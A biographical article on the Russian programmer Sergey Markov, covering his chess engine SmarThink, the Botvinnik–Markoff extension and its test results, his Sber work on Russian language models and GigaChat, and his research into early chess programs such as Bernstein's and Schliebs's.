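# Sergey Markov: chess programmer, Sber machine-learning researcher and founder of 22century.ru

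## Who Markov is, and his chess engine SmarThink

Sergey Markov (Сергей Марков) is a Russian programmer and writer on artificial intelligence. He wrote the chess engine SmarThink, directs machine-learning research at Sber, Russia's largest bank, and founded the popular-science site 22century.ru. Chess programmers know him as Sergei Markoff. Both spellings are valid transliterations, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Sergei Markoff* page. He is not Sergei Alexandrovich Markov, the political scientist born in 1958. Publication databases also mix up his papers with those of other people of the same name, so a paper by "S. Markov" is his only if the affiliation fits.

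From September 2002, Markov posted SmarThink releases and ideas about search on the Computer Chess Club, an internet forum for chess engine programmers. One of those ideas, a rule for deciding when to search deeper, is now named after him. In 2019 he was still posting on the forum's successor, by then about early chess machines.

### How a chess engine searches

A chess engine tries out moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. Programmers measure the depth of this search in plies, where one ply is one move by one side. At the end of each line, an evaluation function scores the position, mostly by adding up material (a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop about 3, a rook about 5), with adjustments for things like king safety. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming each side picks its best move. *Computer Chess Programming Theory*, an introduction for programmers,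 summarizes this as "The worse your opponent's best reply is, the better your move."

Suppose White can play A or B, and the engine looks two plies ahead. After A, Black has two replies, which lead to scores of +1 and 0 for White. Black will choose the 0, so A is worth 0. After B, the first reply the engine checks wins a knight, for a score of −3. The engine can drop B without checking Black's other replies, because this one already makes B worse than A. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the answer. With 35 legal moves in every position, a four-ply search ends in about 1.5 million positions. If the engine tries the best move first every time, pruning cuts that to about 2,450.

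Stopping at a fixed depth causes errors of its own. Lecture notes from the University of California, Irvine, *ICS 180A, Spring 1997*, describe a program that searches seven levels deep and has a knight stuck in a corner, where the opponent can win it within those seven levels. By giving up a pawn elsewhere, the program can delay the capture just enough to push it outside the search. The program then scores the line as losing a pawn instead of a knight, but in the game it loses both. This is called the horizon effect. Tony Marsland traces it to a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Hans Berliner, in an encyclopedia article quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example of Berliner's in which the program gives up a rook for a lesser piece because doing so appears to save a whole piece.

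Engines have two standard defences. Quiescence search follows captures past the nominal depth until the position is quiet, and search extensions give selected lines more depth than the rest.

The null move began as a way to save time. Before trying any real move, the engine lets the side to move pass, then searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth (two plies less in the very small engine documented in *Micro-Max 4*). If the position is still good enough after the opponent has had a free move, a real move would almost certainly be good enough too, and the engine abandons the branch. This assumes that moving is better than passing, which is false in zugzwang, where every legal move makes things worse. According to *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008), engines therefore avoid the null move in endgames with little left but kings and pawns. The paper adds that the reduced search is open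 to the horizon effect and can miss a tactical threat.

When passing turns out badly, though, the reply that punishes the pass shows what the opponent was threatening to do. Programmers call this reply the threat move, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Threat Move* page defines it as one that refutes the null move by a considerable margin. Markov based his extension on the threat move.

### SmarThink from 2002 to 2018

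The Chessprogramming wiki's *SmarThink* page lists forum posts about the engine starting in September 2002, when Markov described a way to search deeper after a passed pawn advances. A month later he offered version 0.12a for download, and by October 2003 he had reached a pre-release of version 0.17. The code is probably a little older than the posts. In January 2018 a user asked why the default memory size was an unusual 10 megabytes, and Markov replied in *SmarThink 1.98 is out* that he didn't know, because he had set it more than 15 years earlier.

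SmarThink uses principal variation search, a common method. The engine fully searches the first move in a position, on the assumption that good ordering has put the best move first. It then runs a quick test of whether each remaining move beats the first, and fully searches only those that pass. SmarThink stood out for the amount of chess knowledge Markov used to guide the search and for its number of search extensions. Dann Corbit, a programmer who had seen the private source code, counted seven categories of extensions and knew of no other program in which nearly as much effort had gone into them.

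Some of this came from Mikhail Botvinnik, the former world champion, who spent years trying to write a program, Pioneer, that would choose moves as a master does. Marsland (1983), in *Albertan Ties for Second in World Championship!?*, thought Pioneer was perhaps less well known than the other Soviet program, the former computer world champion Kaissa. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Botvinnik's early ideas concerned maps of attack and defence, and trajectories, the paths along which a piece can reach a target. Markov used a form of trajectory analysis in SmarThink.

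The Chessprogramming wiki lists SmarThink's programming language as C, while other descriptions list it as C++. The two languages overlap so much that both could fairly describe the same code.

SmarThink won the Russian computer chess championship in 2004 and the championship of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, in 2005. The references for both titles lead back to the engine's own website, so the claims probably come from Markov. At the 2008 Commonwealth championship in Moscow, SmarThink came third behind WildCat and Strelka, having drawn with Strelka in 75 moves in the first round.

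These were regional events, and by world standards SmarThink was a good engine well short of the top. In the 2011 forum thread *Smarthink 1.20*, one participant rated it above 2800 Elo, when the best engines were above 3300. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the score between them, and a player rated 500 points lower can expect about 5% of the points. The thread's opening post praises SmarThink for finding moves that other engines dismiss and that stronger engines seldom refute outright. The participant who quoted the ratings found that hard to reconcile with a 500-point gap, but a user's impression from home analysis is weak evidence against such a gap.

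By then Markov seemed to have given up the engine. A Dutch company, Lokasoft, had distributed it with copy protection, and Steve Maughan, another engine author, regretted in the same thread that development had apparently stopped. It started again in 2013, and ten numbered versions followed between that November and January 2018. The announcements show a change of method. Markov's *SmarThink 1.50 released*, at New Year 2014, mainly lists new chess knowledge, including terms for pawn chains, the spread of the pawns and an imbalance of attacks. *SmarThink v1.97 is available* (2016) lists mostly changes to speed and search, along with further tuning of the evaluation. The main change in *SmarThink 1.98 is out* (2018) was a massive tuning of evaluation and search together. The wiki classes this work as automated tuning, in which a program, rather than the programmer, adjusts the numerical weights.

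Markov wrote that he hoped for a gain of about 30 Elo from SmarThink 1.50, and he estimated gains of 30 to 50 Elo for version 1.97 and 50 for 1.98.

### The Botvinnik–Markoff extension

Markov proposed the rule on 1 October 2003, in a post that called it the "same threat extension" and offered it as a cure for the horizon problem. The present name came later. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Botvinnik-Markoff Extension* page, his inspiration was Botvinnik's work on Pioneer, in particular the way of finding targets of attack and defence. The rule itself is short:

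1. In a position with White to move, the engine lets White pass and searches Black's replies.
2. If passing costs White something, the engine stores the reply that did the damage as the threat at this ply.
3. The engine goes on to White's real moves and Black's answers. Two plies later it is White's turn again, and the engine repeats the test and gets a threat there as well.
4. If the two threats match, White's move in between has not dealt with the danger, and the engine searches this line deeper.

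Corbit later quoted the condition from an old forum post, without naming its author:

`if(SameTarget(ThreatMove[Ply],ThreatMove[Ply-2])) extend_flag=true;`

The comparison goes back two plies rather than one because the ply in between belongs to the other side. The name `SameTarget` suggests a looser test than the one described in the wiki, which requires the threat move itself to be the same. If the code compares targets, two different pieces threatening the same knight would also count as a match.

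In one example position, White is to move and has a king on g1, a rook on a1, a bishop on h7 and pawns on a2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on d7, a rook on h8 and pawns on a7, f7 and g6. White's bishop is trapped. Black's rook attacks it, and White cannot defend it in time. It can move only to g8, where the rook takes it, or to g6, where it at least wins a pawn before Black recaptures.

Suppose the engine has four plies left to search, after which it considers only captures. After most White moves, it immediately finds that Black's rook can take the bishop. But White can first give two checks: the rook goes to d1, the king steps to e7, the rook goes to e1, and the king steps to f8. That uses up the four plies. It is now White's turn, White need not capture anything, and the bishop is still on the board, so the engine scores the line as if the bishop were safe, although the checks have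 only delayed its loss beyond the search horizon.

With Markov's rule, the null move in the starting position reveals the threat of rook takes h7. After the first check and the king's reply, the engine lets White pass again and finds the same threat, so it extends the search by, say, one ply. After the second check and the king's move to f8, White has no safe check left, but the engine still has a ply for White to make some other move. The search of captures then finds that the bishop is lost, and the score no longer treats it as saved.

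Many engines already search deeper after checks, which would also help here. Markov's rule is more general because it is triggered by the remaining threat, whatever kind of move delays it. A pawn push that attacks a piece, or an offer to exchange queens, can delay a loss just as a check can.

Markov's rule seems better described as inspired by Botvinnik than as a piece of Pioneer. Mike Sherwin objected in *Computers, Chess and Long-Range Planning, by Michail M. Botvinnik* (2021), a discussion of Botvinnik's book, that the rule misses the book's main point. As Sherwin read it, Botvinnik wanted to search deeper when two quiet moves, neither of them a threat alone, make a threat together. Markov's rule detects only threats that already exist.

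### What the tests found

Other programmers tried the rule at once. On 2 October 2003, a day after Markov's post, Tord Romstad opened a thread about a test match. Romstad later wrote Glaurung, the engine Stockfish was developed from. The next day he gave the score as 111.5–89.5 "after 200 games", and later readers took this as a good result for the extension. The scores add up to 201, so either there was one more game than he wrote or one of the scores is a point off.

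For a score share *s*, the Elo difference is 400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)). With 111.5 points out of 201, *s* is 0.555 and the difference is about 38 points. Correcting the slip would barely change this, since 111.5–88.5 would give 40 and 110.5–89.5 would give 37. A gain of 38 Elo would be large for a single line of code.

If two equal versions draw 30% of their games, the total score over 201 games has a standard deviation of about 5.9 points. The winner finished 11 points above an even score, a little under two standard deviations. Equal versions would produce a gap at least this wide by luck, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

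Romstad had asked the forum for such a calculation, and Dieter Buerssner (2003) supplied one in *Re: Test match with the Botvinnik-Markoff extension*. He simulated a million matches of 200 games between equal opponents, with White winning 40% of the games, Black winning 30%, and the rest drawn. A result more lopsided than 111.5–88.5 occurred in 4.6% of the matches, or 5.5% if that score itself is included. Buerssner had noticed that the reported score added up to 201. If the true score was 110.5–89.5, his table would put the figure at 8%. He concluded that the winner was quite likely the better program.

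Sune Fischer (2003), in a reply under the same heading, thought this answered the wrong question. Buerssner had calculated how probable the score was assuming equal strength, but a programmer wants to know how confident to be, given the score, that the higher scorer is stronger. The two questions do differ, and the answer to Fischer's depends on what one expected beforehand. Someone who thought any difference in strength equally likely would be about 97% sure that the extension helps. Someone who expected a new search rule to gain or lose ten Elo or so, which is closer to how most such rules turn out, would be about 80% sure and would estimate the gain at about 7 Elo rather than 38.

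That is close to what Don Dailey, who wrote the engine Komodo, found seven years later. In *Botvinnik Markov revisited* (June 2010), he asked what had become of the idea. He had read the enthusiastic old posts but was not aware of anyone using it, and his own test, then still running, showed it to be "worth a few elo". He gave no number of games or margin of error. His figure does not really conflict with Romstad's, since the usual 95% range around Romstad's result runs from about −2 to +79 Elo. Two hundred games are too few to tell a gain of 5 Elo from zero, which takes around 13,000.

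Corbit corrected Dailey's remark that nobody used the rule, replying in the same thread that SmarThink "definitely does that", if the rule means detecting threats by null move and looking back two plies. Outside SmarThink, the rule does seem to have fallen out of use. Dailey did not remember seeing it in Stockfish, and guessed that Romstad had eventually rejected it or that other code using the threat move had replaced it. Stockfish had a related rule, a "Threat Extension", until a change of 15 January 2013 removed it as a "great code simplification", according to Next Chess Move's page for that day's build. In another thread, *Interesting ideas*, a programmer reported trying to use the null-move threat to order moves, but after about 70,000 games the gain was still slightly smaller than the margin of error.

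A plausible reason the idea did not last is that engine authors were moving from extensions, which search promising moves deeper, to reductions, which search unpromising ones less deeply. Corbit argued that the two are equivalent, since extending one move out of nine by a ply is the same as reducing the other eight. Edmund, another participant in *Botvinnik Markov revisited*, replied that this holds only at the root or if the engine does it throughout the search. Maughan preferred reductions because seemingly harmless extensions had often made his own search explode. Dailey agreed that reductions were easier to control, but noted that when an engine searches to depth one, then two, then three, only extensions let a single further step uncover something several plies deeper. He thought every good program mixed the two.

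In the 2011 thread, Maughan also named Markov as one of the early pioneers of late move reductions, then called history reductions, which reduce the search depth for moves that come late in the engine's ordering. Nearly every strong engine now uses them. This is one colleague's recollection, and it makes Markov one of several early users, not the inventor. If it is right, Markov contributed to a technique that mattered far more than the one named after him.

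Chess programmers respected Markov more for his ideas than for his results. Romstad tested his proposal within a day or so, and Dailey was still looking it up seven years later. Maughan called SmarThink original and its search techniques imaginative, and added that Markov often posted them for others to use. None of the three treated SmarThink as a leading engine, and the measured benefit of Markov's best-known idea is small and uncertain.

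## Research at Sber and the Russian language models

Markov wrote SmarThink himself. At Sber he has published with as many as 19 co-authors, so it is much harder to tell which results are his.

By late 2021, Markov was chief of the experimental machine learning systems department at SberDevices, the bank's devices and AI subsidiary (also called SaluteDevices), according to Serokell's interview *How Sber Built ruDALL-E*. In June 2026, Sber's *Machine Learning R&D Department* page listed him as the department's managing director. *Эпоха разумных систем*, a December 2025 interview in the Belarusian science magazine Наука и инновации, describes him as Sberbank's director for the development of AI technologies and the leader of research on GigaChat, Sber's family of language models, and Kandinsky, its image generator. The two titles may well describe one job, since the department's fields include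 language processing, computer vision and generative art.

Sber has AI groups besides Markov's department, including the Practical Artificial Intelligence Center under Gleb Gusev, which Sber describes as its main centre of AI expertise. A Sber model may therefore be the work of another department, or of Markov's colleagues in his own.

His papers are firmer evidence, but not all those listed under his name appear to be his. The *Sergey Markov* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists eight different works. Three give his affiliation as SberDevices or SaluteDevices, and one of those includes an e-mail address with "sergei.markoff", the spelling chess programmers know. A 2022 report on ruCLIP, a component of Sber's first image generator, shares several authors with these papers and is very probably his too. A 2021 paper on recognizing silently spoken words from brain signals could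 be his, but the listing doesn't give enough information to tell. The other three appear to be by other people. Papers from 2019 and 2020 on software engineering share three co-authors with each other but none with the Sber papers, and a 2010 paper on collecting labels shares no co-authors with any of the others.

### Why Russian needed its own models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could fill a given place. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network predicts tokens across a large body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the correct tokens more probable. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of one task.

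Most current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Markov dates the real breakthrough in generative AI to this design. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates that list using the other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. For example, the Russian word «замок» can mean a castle or a lock, and the network can shift its representation towards "castle" if the word for "hill" appears nearby, or towards "lock" if the word for "door" does.

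Developers built most of these models for English. Multilingual models also covered Russian, but they split their capacity among dozens of languages, and a shared vocabulary tends to break Russian words into more pieces. Before Sber, the DeepPavlov project had trained a Russian version of Google's BERT model. The internet company Yandex later released its own Russian models, the largest of which was YaLM-100B, with 100 billion parameters.

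### Thirteen models

*A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023) describes 13 models of three kinds that SberDevices had released over several years under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Markov is tenth of the 13 authors in the full version.

An encoder reads a whole text at once, including what follows each word, and turns it into numbers useful for sorting and labelling texts. A decoder reads from left to right and predicts the next token, so it can generate text. An encoder-decoder uses an encoder to read one text and a decoder to write another, such as a summary of an article.

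| Kind | Models (parameters) | Training text | Pretraining task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ruBERT-base (178M), ruBERT-large (427M) | 30 GB | Fill in hidden tokens; judge whether one sentence follows another |
| Encoder | ruRoBERTa-large (355M) | 250 GB | Fill in hidden tokens |
| Encoder | ruELECTRA-small (42M), -medium (85M), -large (427M) | 70 GB | Spot tokens that a second network has swapped in |
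| Decoder | ruGPT-3-small (125M), -medium (355M), -large (760M) | 450 GB | Predict the next token |
| Encoder-decoder | ruT5-base (222M), ruT5-large (737M) | 300 GB | Restore missing stretches of text |
| Encoder-decoder | FRED-T5-large (820M), FRED-T5-XL (1.74B) | 300 GB | Restore missing stretches of six kinds; continue a text |

The models were trained on different mixtures of text from Wikipedia, news sites, books, film subtitles and web pages. ruBERT used only Wikipedia and news, while the ruGPT-3 models also used web pages, books and the English Wikipedia. Training ran for eight days on 16 graphics processors for the smaller ruBERT, and for 45 days on 112 newer ones for FRED-T5-XL.

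The main test was Russian SuperGLUE, a benchmark of nine reading and reasoning tasks used to compare models. FRED-T5-XL scored 75.2 out of 100, above the best earlier entry, a smaller YaLM model from Yandex (71.1), but below people (81.1). Models built for Russian also outscored multilingual ones, with ruT5-large at 68.3 against 56.0 for its counterpart mT5-large, and ruRoBERTa-large at 68.1 against 63.9 for XLM-R-large. Yandex's encoder RuLeanALBERT scored 69.8, higher than any of Sber's six encoders. The ruGPT-3 models scored between 43.8 and 50.5, but they took the test without fine-tuning, so their scores are not comparable with the others.

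Results varied widely between tasks. On one reading comprehension task, FRED-T5-XL scored 91.7 and people scored 80.6. On a task that involves working out what a pronoun refers to, people scored 84.0, while 12 of the 13 models scored exactly 66.9. Models with such different designs were unlikely to get the same score by chance, so they had probably learned to always give the more common answer.

Some automatic scores on the writing tasks mean little. In text simplification, which required rewriting a sentence in plainer words, the best model, FRED-T5-large, scored 43.95 on the public test. Returning the sentence unchanged scored 43.90, and on the private test it beat every model. Human rewrites scored about 66. In removing insults from messages, FRED-T5-XL scored 58.5 on a combined measure of politeness, meaning and fluency, while human rewrites scored 49.0. On a measure of overlap with reference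 answers, people scored 77.0 and the model 58.1. Zmitrovich and colleagues recommend having people compare the outputs side by side.

### MERA and the gap to people

By the time that paper appeared, fine-tuning a model for each task was going out of fashion. Users wanted one model that could follow instructions, but there was no good test of this in Russian. *MERA* (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024), presented at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, introduced one. It has 21 tasks covering ten skills. Eleven, such as arithmetic and common sense, need no special training, and six resemble exams, including programming and Russia's school-leaving exam. The other four concern ethics and do not count towards the total score because there is no consensus on the right answers.

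The rules are meant to keep comparisons fair. The answers to the scored tests are private, so developers cannot train on them. Each question has a fixed instruction, taken from several versions written for the task, because wording can change a model's score considerably. The model also receives up to five solved examples, depending on the task.

For multiple-choice questions, the scoring program computes the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and takes the most probable one. The model doesn't have to write anything, so bad formatting can't lower its score on these questions. For other tasks, the model generates its answer by choosing the most probable token at each step. The total score is the plain average over the 17 scored tasks.

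Among 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters, Mistral, a French model with 7 billion, scored highest, at 40.0. People scored 88.7 and random guessing scored 20.5. The gap between models and people was small in simple arithmetic, where the best model got 95.1% right. No model gave an exactly correct answer to any of the questions from a quiz show, while people got 64.5% right. Every model did worse than random guessing on the school-leaving exam.

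Ten of the 19 models came from Sber, and they did badly. Their best, ruGPT-3.5, scored 20.8, hardly more than guessing, although it had almost twice as many parameters as Mistral. FRED-T5-XL, the winner on Russian SuperGLUE, scored 19.1. Part of the reason is that nobody had fine-tuned these models for the tasks. The amount of training probably mattered too. The ruGPT-3 models were trained on 80 billion tokens, while the larger version of Meta's Llama 2, which scored 36.8, was trained on about 2 trillion. An advantage in Russian helped between models with comparable training, but not enough to make up for a 25-fold difference in the amount of text.

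Sixteen of the 20 authors worked at SaluteDevices, so a company that sells language models largely wrote the test for them, although an industry association, AI Alliance Russia, led the project and academic partners took part. The scores of Sber's own models show no sign of favouritism. A more practical weakness was that MERA's method requires a model's internal probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for ChatGPT or GPT-4, so the comparison left out the strongest systems of its day. These scores and those of the 13 models are now out of date.

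Markov is the last of the 20 authors. In this field the head of the group is often listed last, which would fit his post, but his place in the list does not show what he did. The acknowledgments credit Tatiana Shavrina, a co-author of the 13-model paper, with inspiring the project.

### TEncDM: writing by removing noise

A decoder writes one token at a time and cannot go back to correct a mistake. *TEncDM* (Shabalin, Meshchaninov and colleagues, 2024; AAAI 2025) develops an alternative based on diffusion, a method already standard for generating images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. It works on the whole text at once, so it can still change any part as it goes.

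Noise is easy to add to an image because its pixels are numbers, but words must first be converted to numbers. Earlier systems replaced each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. TEncDM instead uses encodings, the numbers that BERT produces after reading the whole text. The word «замок», which can mean "castle" or "lock", would therefore have a different encoding for each meaning.

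If z₀ is the encoding of a real text and ε is random noise, the training program mixes them:

zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

Here t runs from 0 (the clean encoding) to 1 (pure noise), and αₜ sets how much of the original remains. The network receives zₜ and learns to predict z₀. To generate text, it starts from pure noise and improves its prediction in 50 steps. A separately trained decoder then turns the result into words. The decoder was trained on slightly damaged encodings, so it can correct small errors.

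The choice of αₜ turned out to matter a great deal:

αₜ = 1 / (1 + d² · tan²(πt/2))

With d = 1, this is the cosine schedule common in image generation. At t = 0.1 it leaves αₜ at 0.98, so the network has an easy task and learns little from it. TEncDM uses d = 9, which lowers αₜ to 0.33 at the same point.

The researchers tested the changes on five-sentence stories in English. They used MAUVE, a measure that compares generated texts with human ones and gives higher scores, up to 1, for better results. Switching from embeddings to encodings raised the score from 0.60 to 0.76. With encodings and the cosine schedule, the score was 0.10. The extra noise therefore made a larger difference than the encodings, though it gets less attention in the paper's title and abstract.

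More steps did not always help. At each step the network also receives its own previous prediction, which improves the text. But each step makes the numbers in that prediction somewhat larger, and beyond about 50 steps they no longer resemble anything the network was trained on, so quality falls.

TEncDM mostly beat comparable diffusion models at paraphrasing, summarizing and simplifying. In summarizing news articles, its best version scored 27.1 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The best earlier diffusion model in the comparison scored 21.9, and FLAN-T5-base, a small conventional model, scored 27.2. In paraphrasing, AR-Diffusion scored slightly higher than TEncDM on one of the three measures. The experiments used networks with roughly 100 million parameters and short English texts, and training slows down considerably as texts get longer. The results are good evidence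 for particular design choices, but they don't show whether the method would work for a large chatbot.

This paper has the least to do with Sber of the three confirmed papers. Five of its nine authors were at HSE University in Moscow, which also supplied computing power. Markov, listed eighth, was the only one from SberDevices. The first two authors, Alexander Shabalin and Viacheslav Meshchaninov, contributed equally.

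### From ruDALL-E to Kandinsky

Sber's first well-known image generator, ruDALL-E, did the opposite and used a method from text to make pictures. Released in 2021, it was an open version of DALL-E, which OpenAI had described but not released. It treated an image as a grid of 32 by 32 tokens and predicted them row by row from a Russian description. It generated several images this way with different settings. Then ruCLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, selected the best one, and another network enlarged it.

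The smaller version, Malevich, had 1.3 billion parameters, and the larger, Kandinsky, had 12 billion. The developers collected 120 million pairs of images and texts, and training took 24,256 GPU-days, equivalent to 66 years on one graphics processor. Markov told Serokell that largely the same team had made ruGPT-3, and that the contributors came from SberDevices, Sber AI, SberCloud, Samara University and the AI Research Institute. His department was therefore one of several groups that worked on the image model.

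Sber kept the name Kandinsky for its later image models. The newest, Kandinsky 6.5, makes images and video, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026).

### GigaChat

Sber launched GigaChat, a competitor to ChatGPT, in 2023. In March 2026 Skoltech, a research university in Moscow, examined it in computer science and mathematics. Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026) describes the exam's two parts. In the first, GigaChat correctly answered 76.9% of 500 new multiple-choice questions written by the university's professors. In the second, eight examiners chose three exam tickets from a pool of 45, each with a theoretical question and a practical task, and asked follow-up questions. They gave it 7 out of 10, a "good".

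GigaChat could not have memorized the answers because the questions were new. The first figure is fairly precise, with a sampling error of about 4 points either way, but the result from three tickets is much less reliable. Skoltech considered the result good enough to compete with a master's graduate, but it reported no scores for students or other models on the same questions, so the exam doesn't show how GigaChat compared with its competitors.

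GigaChat 4 followed on 26 November 2026. It has 708 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as FRED-T5-XL, but uses only 41 billion of them for any one token (Faisal, 2026, *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*). The network contains 256 specialized parts called experts and sends each token through a few of them, plus one that all tokens share. This lets the model store a lot of knowledge while keeping running costs down. The main model has the same MIT licence as the 13 earlier ones, although US sanctions on Sber limit who can use it. A smaller version with 37 billion parameters is free only for non-commercial use by individuals.

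The larger change is that the model can plan a task, use other programs, check the result and correct its mistakes, working for several hours and through more than a hundred steps. In one test it turned a Mario game into a Mac program from the cartridge file, without the source code, according to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). Sber presented this as catching up. CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), which relays the bank's announcement, notes that the world's leading models could already work this way.

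GigaChat 4 can process a million tokens at once, or more than 2,000 pages, while the generative models in the 2023 paper were limited to 2,048 tokens or fewer. An ordinary transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text 500 times as long needs about 250,000 times as many comparisons. GigaChat 4 uses linear attention, which replaces most of these comparisons with a running summary of fixed size. This makes it partly a recurrent network, the type that transformers displaced. A year earlier, Markov had told Наука и инновации that a complete return to recurrent designs within five years was quite possible, though he would not predict it.

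It is unknown whether he helped make that choice. The magazine credits him with leading the research on GigaChat, but dblp's list, which runs to May 2025, has no GigaChat paper under his name. Markov plays down individual credit. In the same interview, he said Sber aimed to build an "innovation machine", a research production line that would no longer depend on talented people working alone and would be many times more efficient than they are.

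## 22century.ru, the history of AI and popular writing

At Sber, Markov works in large teams. What he writes about the history of AI, and for general readers, is more his own.

He founded the popular-science site 22century.ru, according to Наука и инновации. Its Russian name, «XX2 ВЕК», means "22nd century". He also wrote a Russian-language history of AI, «Охота на электроовец. Большая книга искусственного интеллекта» ("Hunting Electric Sheep: The Big Book of Artificial Intelligence"). The title alludes to Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*

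In June 2019 Markov told other chess programmers on their forum that he was working on a book about AI, presumably this one, and that his research for it had led him to early chess programs. He had just started two threads about these programs, both on 6 June according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

### Who was Alex Bernstein?

In 1957 a team at IBM under Alex Bernstein finished the first program that could play a full game of chess. A program at Los Alamos used a six-by-six board without bishops. The *New York Times* wrote about Bernstein at the time, but in 2019 Markov could not find even his year of birth.

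Markov began with only scattered information about Bernstein. Some books described Bernstein as a US intercollegiate chess champion, which other sources did not support, and Markov wondered whether someone had confused him with another player, Sidney Bernstein. The computer scientist John McCarthy recalled meeting Bernstein at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field of AI got its name. McCarthy recommended alpha-beta pruning to him, but Bernstein was unconvinced. Markov also found an online record of an Alex Bernstein who had worked for IBM and lived in Missouri, but said he wasn't sure it was the same man.

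Markoff (2019) then found an interview with Bernstein in *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, and copied out several pages of the book in *The mystery of Alex Bernstein*. Bernstein told McCorduck that he had once failed two college courses because he was playing so much chess. He went on to graduate work in medieval literature, and learned about computers in the army.

The interview also covers how Bernstein developed the program. He first spent six months going through about 500 chess openings and scoring positions, but gave up because he could not make sense of the results. He found a better approach in *My System*, a book on strategy by the chess master Aron Nimzowitsch. The finished program worked through a series of questions in order of importance, starting with whether the king was in check and whether either side could win material. It used the answers to pick a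 few promising moves and examined only those in depth.

This is riskier than alpha-beta pruning because the program dropped moves that only looked unpromising, so it could miss a brilliant one. On its first run, a bug made it resign immediately. Later it played what Bernstein called "a sort of respectable beginner's game".

McCorduck mentions that Alex Bernstein's father was a well-known European mathematician. In July 2020 Markov posted a passage from a historical paper about a mathematician who fitted that description, Vladimir Bernstein. He was born in St Petersburg in 1900 and, according to Whittington in *The mystery of Alex Bernstein*, entered university at barely 17, during the 1917 revolutions. He fled Russia in the winter of 1919 and was shot on the way to Finland. He later took a doctorate in Paris, taught in Milan and Pavia, and died in 1936.

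A few hours later Elizabeth Rand, who called Alex Bernstein her father, replied in the same thread that Vladimir was her grandfather. She remembered hearing about the bullet wound, from which he lost a lung. She wrote that Alex was born Alexei in Milan on 14 December 1930, that his grandmother brought him to New York in about 1940, and that he died on 11 March 1999.

Rand's posts are family recollections, not documents, and they conflict with the paper on one point. She believed Vladimir was still alive, though too ill to travel, when the children left Italy, which would have been about four years after his recorded death. But the wound, the city and the father's profession all match, so the identification looks sound. Rand joined the forum the day before Markov posted the passage and may well have pointed him to Vladimir.

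The championship remains unconfirmed. Markov asked Rand, who didn't know but remembered her father playing twelve games at a time at fundraisers and never losing. Bernstein told McCorduck that he gave up chess after the term in which he failed his courses, so if he did win a college title, he probably won it early.

### Schliebs and his "paper machine"

Markov's other thread, *Widely unknown pioneering chess "paper machine" by Gunter Sсhliebs*, was about a program that had perhaps never run on a computer. A "paper machine" is a set of rules exact enough for a machine, which a person carries out by hand. Alan Turing devised one for chess, and in 1950 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published the design that most later chess programs drew on. Markov described a third, which Günter Schliebs had published in a German radio-engineering journal in 1953. He wrote that Western sources never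 mentioned it, and nobody in the thread contradicted him. He knew of it from 1950s Soviet textbooks by the computer scientist Anatoly Kitov, who discussed it alongside Shannon's work.

Relying on Kitov, Markov listed the values the program gave to pieces and its penalties for weak pawns: 0.5 for a backward pawn, 0.4 for an isolated one and 0.3 for a doubled one. One of Kitov's books valued an ordinary pawn at 0.5 instead of 1, which Markov suspected was a mistake. When Dann Corbit asked for a playable version, Markov replied that it would take only a few minutes to make, but he wanted to see the original article first because Kitov was unclear about the search and how the program scored mobility.

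He was right to wait. Five days later he found the article and posted a scan. Gerd Isenberg, another chess programmer, then set Schliebs's evaluation function next to Shannon's, and they were the same:

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

Each Δ is a side's count minus its opponent's. K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and M counts the available moves. A side with an extra pawn, one doubled pawn and four more moves than its opponent scores 1 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. With the penalties Markov had taken from Kitov, the score would be 1.1. A version built from Kitov's books would therefore have scored positions differently. It would probably have searched differently too. Markov had gathered from Kitov that Schliebs searched to a fixed depth, whereas Isenberg found ideas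 in the article about selecting moves and waiting for a quiet position.

The original article also made Schliebs look less like a pioneer. He cited Shannon, but the forum member syzygy showed that Schliebs had copied far more than the citation suggested, including the argument that every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Schliebs tended to make mistakes where he departed from Shannon. For instance, a program needs to know the last move to decide whether a pawn can be captured en passant, but Schliebs recorded which pawns had already advanced one square.

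Another reader was impressed that a 1953 article mentioned automatic tuning of the program, the method Markov used for SmarThink 65 years later. Shannon's paper had already suggested that too. Markov had recovered a forgotten source that some Soviet readers had encountered alongside Shannon's, but little in it was new.

### Early Soviet chess programs

Isenberg also asked what Markov knew about early Soviet programs. A 1961 chess bulletin had described one, by the computer scientist Mikhail Shura-Bura, that found the best move in 58 seconds. Markov suspected that the bulletin's journalist had mixed it up with the program that later became Kaissa, the computer world champion of 1974.

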